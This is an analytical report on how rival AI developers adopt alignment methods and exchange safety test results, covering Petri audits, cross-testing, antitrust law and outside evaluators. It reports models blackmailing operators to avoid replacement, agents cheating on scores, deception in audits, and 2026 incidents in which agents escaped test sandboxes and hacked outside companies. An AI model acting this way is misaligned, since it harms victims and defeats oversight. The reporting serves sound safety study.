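Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a way to audit a model without changing it, so the audit doesn't reduce its performance. A researcher first writes a short scenario in ordinary language. In one, an AI system that gives financial advice discovers that its operators will update it the next day to recommend riskier investments, because these bring in higher fees. An "auditor" model plays the people involved, makes up the necessary files and software, and talks to the model under test. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse, and the researcher reads the most worrying cases.

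For Petri's launch, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios the researcher chooses. A full run produced 555 conversations and 2,775 scores per model, and nearly all of the work was automated. A rival that wants to use Petri needs access to capable models and a few people to write scenarios and read transcripts.

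Meta is a clear case of a rival adopting Petri. The contents list of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, includes no automated alignment audit. Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had a section on results from Petri 3.0. Meta ran 173 scenarios and scored misaligned behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.74, close to GPT-5.5 (1.68) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.55) and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.58). However, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to deceive users, and did worse than both GPT-5.5 and Claude at avoiding a kind of hallucination.

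Meta also adapted the tool to its own idea of good behaviour, and the work this took suggests it wanted more than a result to publish. It wrote a list of principles, including honesty and staying correctable by Meta, and used Petri's companion tool, Bloom, to generate 437 scenarios meant to make the model break them. Models from two other companies each pressured Muse Spark three times in every scenario, and Meta counted the worst result. Meta's own second, stricter judge found violations in about 19% of cases. In many of the worst cases, Muse Spark refused several times before accepting a forged approval.

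One obstacle to adoption is that a company may not want others to judge its models by a competitor's test. When Anthropic launched its auditing tool Petri, it found slight evidence that some judge models favoured models from their own family. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that other companies would see the results as neutral. For its main audit, Meta averaged the results of three auditors, one each from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

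Other organisations use Petri. The UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers used it in an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5. That shows outsiders can audit a model with Petri, but not that the model's developer uses it.

Widespread use also has a drawback, because companies relying on the same scenarios may all miss the same problem. Models often recognise that they are in a test, for example. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor, which together cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Anyone using the tool can benefit from such a fix, but earlier users had been relying on less realistic tests.

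### Automating the search for methods

Petri can show a developer that its model deceives people, but it can't show how to stop the deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried to automate the search for fixes. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results before trying again, for up to 48 hours per run.

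The leading methods beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures, and the ones selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that measurably reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison was uneven because the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

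At about $4 an hour each, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. It had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Even so, a method that works in days could greatly reduce the delay part of the alignment tax. Leike had argued that it is acceptable for an AI system doing alignment research to be expensive to run, because it doesn't have to compete for customers. If its work would normally cost 1% of a new model's development budget, making it eleven times as expensive would raise the share only to 11%.

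The researchers published their code and tested their methods on open models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. Those companies weren't involved, so the tests aren't evidence that they have adopted the methods, and the study is too recent to learn much from rivals' reports. A company that wants to use the system also has to supervise it, because the researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

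### Do methods spread because they improve the product?

Constitutional AI fits this explanation well, since DeepSeek used it to get better answers. Petri fits less well because an audit doesn't make a model more useful, although good results help with marketing, and Meta's report compares its model with competitors' models. A better explanation for both is that they take few resources to adopt and don't make a company's model worse. Deliberative alignment complicates this, because it also seems to take few resources for a company with a reasoning model, yet there is little sign of rivals using it. They may use it without saying so, or prefer their own methods. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much the resources required matter compared with publicity or researchers' preferences.

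Customers reward safety they can see. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI reports that its first open model refuses 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure matters commercially because a model is less useful each time it refuses a harmless request. Rivals should readily adopt a method that improves both figures.

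A method that only prevents a rare catastrophe has no such advantage. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 conversations and a new method halves that rate. A company that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster without the method, and about a 95% chance with it. The company would probably see the same result either way, while any loss of performance would show up every day. Tests that provoke the failure make it easier to see, as Apollo's did, but only if someone already knows what to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test.

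A leader that wants rivals to adopt such a method can do most of the other work itself. It could release working code and training data, show that the method doesn't reduce performance on common tasks, and build a test that exposes the rare failure. If the method does reduce performance somewhat, a company that doubts the danger is unlikely to adopt it just because it was published.

### Companies are publishing less

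Rivals can copy only what a leader releases. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. The shortest lead in Karnofsky's nearcast is also six months, so a rival might finish training its next model before it could read about an embargoed method.

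The embargo mainly concerned commercially valuable research, but staff told the newspaper that safety-related work had suffered too. They said DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security weaknesses. DeepMind did continue to publish safety research, including a long paper that same month on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence.

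Companies also reveal less about their models than they used to. Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index had changed some of its questions. Training data was among the least disclosed subjects, which makes adoption especially hard to trace. A company can run a public audit such as Petri and report the score, but outsiders usually can't see which alignment methods shaped its training. Meta, for instance, chose not to describe Muse Spark 1.1's training data or all of its safeguards. It withheld the safeguard details for safety, because they could help people get around the safeguards.

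### Adoption does not have to slow the race

Even a well-documented adoption provides little evidence about race pressure. Meta based its decision to release Muse Spark 1.1 on its own safety framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It reported the Petri audit separately, in a chapter on the model's behaviour. Perhaps a very bad audit score would have delayed the release, but the score was good, so nobody outside the company can tell.

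When OpenAI cut the time needed to align a model from nine months to three, it could have spent the six months saved on further testing or released the model six months earlier. A rival that copies a faster method has the same choice. Gan's model predicts that labs would use part of the saved time to release sooner, but no one has measured this at a real company. Measuring it would require records of how long developers spend on pre-release testing before and after they adopt a rival's method.

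## How do rivals exchange test results, and what stands in the way?

A company can copy a rival's alignment method without telling anyone how its own models behave. Exchanging test results is harder to arrange because each side learns where the other's models fail. But the exchange can give developers some assurance that their competitors are being careful, which published methods cannot provide.

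OpenAI and Anthropic have tried cross-testing, in which a developer tests the safety of a competitor's models. AI companies also pass warnings to each other through an industry body, and some have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. But companies fear giving away trade secrets, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts what rivals may agree on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

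In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies published separate reports in August.

The testers used an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. An API doesn't reveal a model's weights or how its developer trained it. Each company also relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. With those filters on, a tester could not have told whether the model itself would have refused. The tested models therefore had less protection than the ones customers were using.

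OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions rather than guess, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and gave more false answers. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic used automated auditors like those it later released as Petri, and judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and sometimes gave detailed help with requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. All the models, including Anthropic's own, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that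 they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests.

These comparisons are rough because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models far better than its rival's. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons. Even so, praise from a competitor is more convincing than praise from the developer, so OpenAI could not have provided the same assurance about o3 by testing it alone.

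It is harder to show that the exercise changed anything. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it had launched a few weeks earlier, was less prone to flattery and false answers and more resistant to misuse. But Anthropic had finished its tests only about a month before that launch, so most of the improvement probably came from work already under way.

Commercial rivalry also interfered that summer. Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. Such access is sensitive because a rival can use it to study the product as well as to look for dangerous behaviour.

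### An agreement that may never have taken effect

Either company could have refused to repeat the 2025 exercise. Early in 2026, they discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks on September 21, and the Korean broadcaster SBS summarized the story in detail in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Under the proposal, each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models, and neither would have kept the other's data.

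Accounts of what happened next differ. Mint wrote that the companies were still negotiating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for an investment site, claimed that they had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. The Information's headline says only that they "neared" a deal, and SBS's summary describes the talks as past. According to SBS, a person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the agreement before July, when OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment.

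The Information had the original source, so the safest reading is that the companies came close to a contract. It is not publicly known whether they signed it, whether they resumed the talks later, or why the talks might have ended.

The reported terms suggest that each side feared the other would save its model's answers and use them to train another model. A promise not to keep data would guard against that, but it could also make findings harder to check. If the tester deletes its transcripts, outsiders can't examine them later for mistakes unless the company that owns the model has kept a copy.

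Limiting the tests to commercial models would do more to weaken the agreement as a remedy for race pressure. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so the agreement would not have covered that model. Each company would also still have had to guess what the other was building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can see its rival's systems only after deployment may discover too late that the rival has been racing.

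Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, proposed in September that AI labs should test each other's models before release, much as scientists review each other's papers. That would give earlier warning, but each company would have to show its competitors an unreleased product.

None of the accounts mentions a duty to publish the results or fix the faults. The agreement could therefore have given each company a legal right to inspect the other's models while leaving governments and other developers no better informed.

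### Private warnings

Cross-testing involves two companies at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets a developer warn several rivals at once. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers weaknesses that could make an AI system unsafe or insecure, attempts to break into or manipulate one, and capabilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm.

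Members share this information voluntarily and in confidence. Suppose one of them discovers that a series of harmless-looking questions gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing the questions would help attackers, but if the company warns the other members privately, they can try the questions on their own models and fix the problem. The company loses little by doing this, since resisting one more jailbreak doesn't make a rival's model more capable.

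A developer has more to lose by sharing a warning about a dangerous capability, because the warning also reveals to competitors how strong its model is. It may stay silent instead, and outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens because the exchange is confidential. The agreement also can't help developers that didn't sign it, such as DeepSeek.

### Are AI companies like airlines?

OpenAI has also held broader safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on September 15, 2026, that the talks had been under way for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The other two companies did not immediately comment, and Lehane's account does not specify what information the three have exchanged. Asianet Newsable reported that the talks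 appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

Lehane said this kind of cooperation had ample precedent, citing the airline industry. In the United States, pilots can report near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before passing the reports on. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Airlines also pool flight data so that they can learn from each other's near misses.

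The comparison with airlines works well for warnings about jailbreaks. A crash frightens every airline's passengers, and an airline that avoids one by learning from a rival doesn't take the rival's customers. AI companies have a similar interest in preventing a disaster that would discredit the whole industry.

But airlines mostly fly aircraft that someone else designed. A report about a faulty rudder helps every airline with the same aircraft and reveals none of their own designs. AI developers are more like Boeing and Airbus. They design the product themselves, so a detailed account of a failure can reveal how the product works.

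Besides sharing information, airlines are subject to government control. The regulator has to certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers, and a federal agency investigates crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Lehane, by contrast, was describing talks that the companies had arranged themselves.

Airlines also cannot simply agree among themselves to fly less. To reduce delays at crowded airports, Congress authorised the transport secretary in 2003 to ask airlines to meet and discuss cutting flights, with the head of the aviation regulator chairing the meeting. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for exchanging safety information, but a poor one for a slowdown that companies arrange without the government.

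### Who controls an outside evaluator's report?

A company that doesn't want a rival examining its models can instead invite embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in a September 2026 essay calling for slower development, and Altman agreed to match the commitment. Rivals would read the evaluators' findings without handling the models. Evaluators could also see a model before its release, which the proposed cross-testing agreement would not have allowed.

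This works only if evaluators can publish bad news. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the discussions who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5.

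The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction might protect secrets, but it would also prevent one team from comparing two companies' latest models, which would help each company judge how careful the other is.

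Both companies denied wanting general control. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that lets an AI company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Such a clause may be harmless or very restrictive, depending on who decides what is confidential.

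Anthropic's terms for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, are more precise. According to Punto Informatico, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's staff can tell them almost everything except user data, legal information and model architecture details. METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in narrow, predefined categories. Anthropic plans to sort evaluators into three tiers with different levels of access, and some will need permission to publish.

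Defining the categories beforehand is better than negotiating over each report, because Anthropic can't invent a new category after reading an embarrassing result. But a model's architecture can affect its safety. Mint describes one technique, recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before answering. This can make the model more capable but harder to monitor. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model works this way may trust the company's monitoring too much. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that such overlaps between trade secrets and risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

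Evaluators may also soften a report without an explicit demand. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

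METR and Redwood stood by their findings, said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

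More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes independent evaluation but does not explain how evaluators should conduct it. Rivals will have more reason to trust a favourable report if the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one without losing access.

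### What antitrust law restricts

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. But they usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition.

The risk therefore depends on what the companies exchange. A warning about a jailbreak doesn't reveal prices or hold back a product. Sharing launch dates or the abilities of unreleased models is riskier, because rivals can use that information to coordinate their plans. Agreeing to delay a model carries the most risk, because the companies would be jointly withholding a product from customers. The ratings below are judgements about how these general principles apply to AI companies, not court rulings.

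| What rivals exchange or agree | Trade-secret concern | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about jailbreaks | Low | Low |
| Test results on released models | Moderate, because testers could copy answers or publish embarrassing findings | Fairly low, unless the companies also agree how to respond |
| Abilities and launch dates of unreleased models | High | Moderate to high |
| A joint delay | Depends on how much they must reveal to check compliance | High |

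Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to explain why their case was different.

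Even sharing safety technology can raise antitrust concerns. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to pool their work on pollution controls. It alleged that they had used the agreement to hold the technology back, since no company could gain an advantage by developing better equipment. The carmakers settled. A similar problem could arise in AI, because if customers favor the company with the best safeguards, requiring companies to share every improvement with their rivals gives them less commercial reason to make any.

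In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar statements don't prove an agreement, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

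### Do the companies need an exemption?

PYMNTS reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety measures without risking accusations of collusion. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant exchanges such as warnings and test results, and Amodei also meant agreements about the pace of development. Altman's refusal to wait would also be legally safe if he meant that OpenAI would act alone, because antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself.

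Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, have proposed an exemption. Press reports describe it as a narrow measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. The full text, in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13, goes further. It would protect two kinds of conduct:

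- exchanging information or assistance about a listed AI danger, in good faith and only to reduce that danger;
- exchanging information or assistance only to coordinate a delay or other limit on developing, training or releasing AI, provided the companies first notify the Attorney General in writing.

Cross-testing could qualify under the clause on listed dangers, since the permitted purposes include testing and evaluation. Those dangers include help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by countries such as China. But many of the 2025 tests measured flattery or false answers, which would probably not count, so companies repeating the whole exercise would still have to rely on ordinary antitrust law for those tests.

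The exemption would give companies a defence in court but would not prevent lawsuits. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for safety. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls to limit its use for purposes other than safety.

The clause on delays is loose in some respects. Companies would have to notify the Attorney General but would not need approval, and the public could not see the notice. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an exchange that was unreasonably anticompetitive. The text states that price-fixing, market division and boycotts remain illegal, but it attaches that statement to the clause on safety information, not the clause on delays. It is also unclear whether the proposal protects the delay itself or only the discussions needed to arrange it, and a cautious company would want that settled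 before relying on the clause.

A nearly identical House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would require companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well. The FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, and under this version it could also ask a court to intervene.

Banks and Schiff offered their exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century and so attracts proposals that might fail alone. It is unclear whether the bill came to include it. The Congressional Record shows that the senators submitted the amendment and the Senate set it aside for possible later action. But Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, and Bloomberg's source also said that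 the proposal had become part of the bill.

By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to combine them. In November, much of the attention moved to proposed limits on selling AI chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December, the negotiators had still not released the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), so it remained unclear whether the exemption had survived.

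### Safety or collusion?

The federal officials who would have to police an antitrust exemption are sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competition.

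A company worried about less careful rivals might, without contradiction, want both rules that bind everyone and an exemption that lets it coordinate with its most important competitors until those rules arrive. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious even if the companies are sincere, because safety and profit could both favour a joint slowdown. In Gan's model, the labs as a group do best when they develop much more slowly. A regulator who saw only the slowdown could not tell whether the companies wanted to avoid a catastrophe or to spend less on competing.

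The charge that leading developers are protecting themselves from competition is less convincing for a simple pause, because smaller companies that carried on would catch up. The charge is stronger if the leaders exchange safety information only among themselves and then persuade customers or governments to demand safeguards that outsiders can't easily provide. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the biggest developers in this way.

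Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the companies to share safety findings with any developer able to keep them secure. The Banks–Schiff text does not require this. It leaves the ban on boycotts in force for exchanges of safety information, but two leading companies could still test each other's models and share nothing with a smaller rival.

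## Does proof of dangerous behaviour change what rivals do?

Sharing test results lowers race pressure only if rivals act on them. A developer may accept that a rival's model behaved badly and still decide that its own models are different, or that the test was too contrived to matter.

Evidence of danger can come from experiments designed to tempt a model to misbehave, such as a 2025 study by Anthropic, or from real incidents. In the summer of 2026, four leading developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and at least two then paused some of their work. But each of the four had its own incident, so it is hard to tell how much any of them responded to a rival's.

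### Blackmail in an invented company

The study grew out of a test that Anthropic described in its system card for Claude 4. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the original scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new model and that the engineer was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

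Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from several developers. According to highlights of the study in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, each model had a harmless business goal at an invented company, and could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal.

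VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both pressures at once. Some models also leaked secret designs, and in the most extreme scenarios they took actions that could have led to someone's death.

Anthropic stressed that blackmail was not unique to its own models. If it had published only Claude's failures, competitors could have treated the behaviour as Anthropic's problem.

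Critics can fairly object that the scenarios were artificial. The researchers planted a compromising secret and left the model no harmless way to achieve its goal. In a real office, a model would usually have other options, such as raising its concerns with a manager. A model that suspects it is being tested could also bias the results in either direction. It might behave better because someone may be watching, or resort to blackmail because the story is so plainly set up for it.

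Anthropic said it was stress-testing the models to find risky behaviour before it did real harm. The company knew of no such behaviour in actual use at the time, according to passages of the study reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The results are a good reason to run such tests and to train models against the behaviour. They give a competitor less reason to delay a product, because a 96% rate in a scenario built to provoke blackmail doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone when used at work.

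A rival could have responded by adding similar tests, changing its training or postponing a release. OpenAI let Anthropic run blackmail scenarios on its models that summer as part of their cross-testing, but this was so close in time to the study that the companies may have planned it already. Meta later audited its own model with Petri, but the blackmail results may not have been the reason. Neither case shows that the study made a rival slow down.

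### The Hugging Face break-in

The incidents of 2026 were harder to dismiss because they had real victims. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's investigators connected the attack to the company's own models on July 20, and OpenAI admitted it publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been taking a test of their hacking ability when they escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

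OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, though earlier accounts had suggested only one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

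The period OpenAI chose leaves out the early warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the channel and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff repaired the system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

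OpenAI therefore had evidence of danger from its own models for about six weeks before the attack, and kept testing. A company that can overlook what its own staff have seen could easily do the same with a rival's paper.

Even the break-in was partly open to the objection that tests are artificial, because OpenAI had run the models without the safeguards that protect its customers. In a later test, it found that the usual ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it. A rival might conclude that the danger affected only the testing of models, not products. OpenAI itself took a broader view and called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

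The table sets the main disclosures beside what the companies paused, restarted, launched and shelved.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosures | Pauses, restarts and launches |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports the break-in | |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | OpenAI has already restricted some research work |
| July 23 | | Anthropic begins a review and halts its cyber evaluations |
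| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | |
| August 4 | OpenAI discloses a separate incident; the UK's AI Security Institute reports one involving Claude Mythos 5 | |
| August 5 | Meta discloses an incident | |
| August 7 | OpenAI says that its unreleased model Astra may have "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules |
| August 18 | | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
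| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its findings, as do METR and Redwood | |
| August 28 | | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| August 31 | Anthropic explains what it has changed | Anthropic says it paused riskier training for several weeks and has resumed most of it |
| September 3 | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents from May | |
| September 20 | | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
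| September 22 | | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | | News reports reveal that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 30 | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| October 1 | | OpenAI resumes training |

### Why Anthropic checked its records

Anthropic gave OpenAI's admission as its reason for looking into its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching old transcripts on July 23, two days after the admission, for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. They found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

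Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, repeats that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation. This explanation is fairly believable, although companies' accounts of their own motives deserve some suspicion. Anthropic would have looked better if it had claimed to have checked without any prompting. Two days also gave politicians little time to apply pressure, although Anthropic could have guessed that people would soon ask about its own tests.

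Anthropic searched its own transcripts because of OpenAI's incident, but it stopped its evaluations only when it found suspicious ones. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have halted any testing if it had found none.

Without OpenAI's admission, the incidents could have stayed hidden much longer. Anthropic had missed them for up to three months, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed them.

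### How Meta and Google found out

Anthropic's three incidents happened in tests it ran with Irregular, a security company that several AI developers use. A faulty configuration had left an internet connection open, and neither company knew until Anthropic's review. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July.

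Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Google, whose Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also learned of its incident from Irregular. The dates suggest that OpenAI's admission led to Anthropic's search, which led to Irregular's warnings. If so, one developer's disclosure exposed break-ins by three other developers' models within about ten days.

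The warnings were useful even to companies that had no wish to slow down, because each had an obvious fault to fix. Irregular said it had resolved all the known problems. But the developers differed widely in how soon they told the public.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents three days after telling Irregular. OpenAI followed on August 4 with a case separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which its model mistook a real website for a fictional target with the same name (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta confirmed its incident the next day, but only after The Information had reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google informed the affected companies and the federal authorities, but did not tell the public until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

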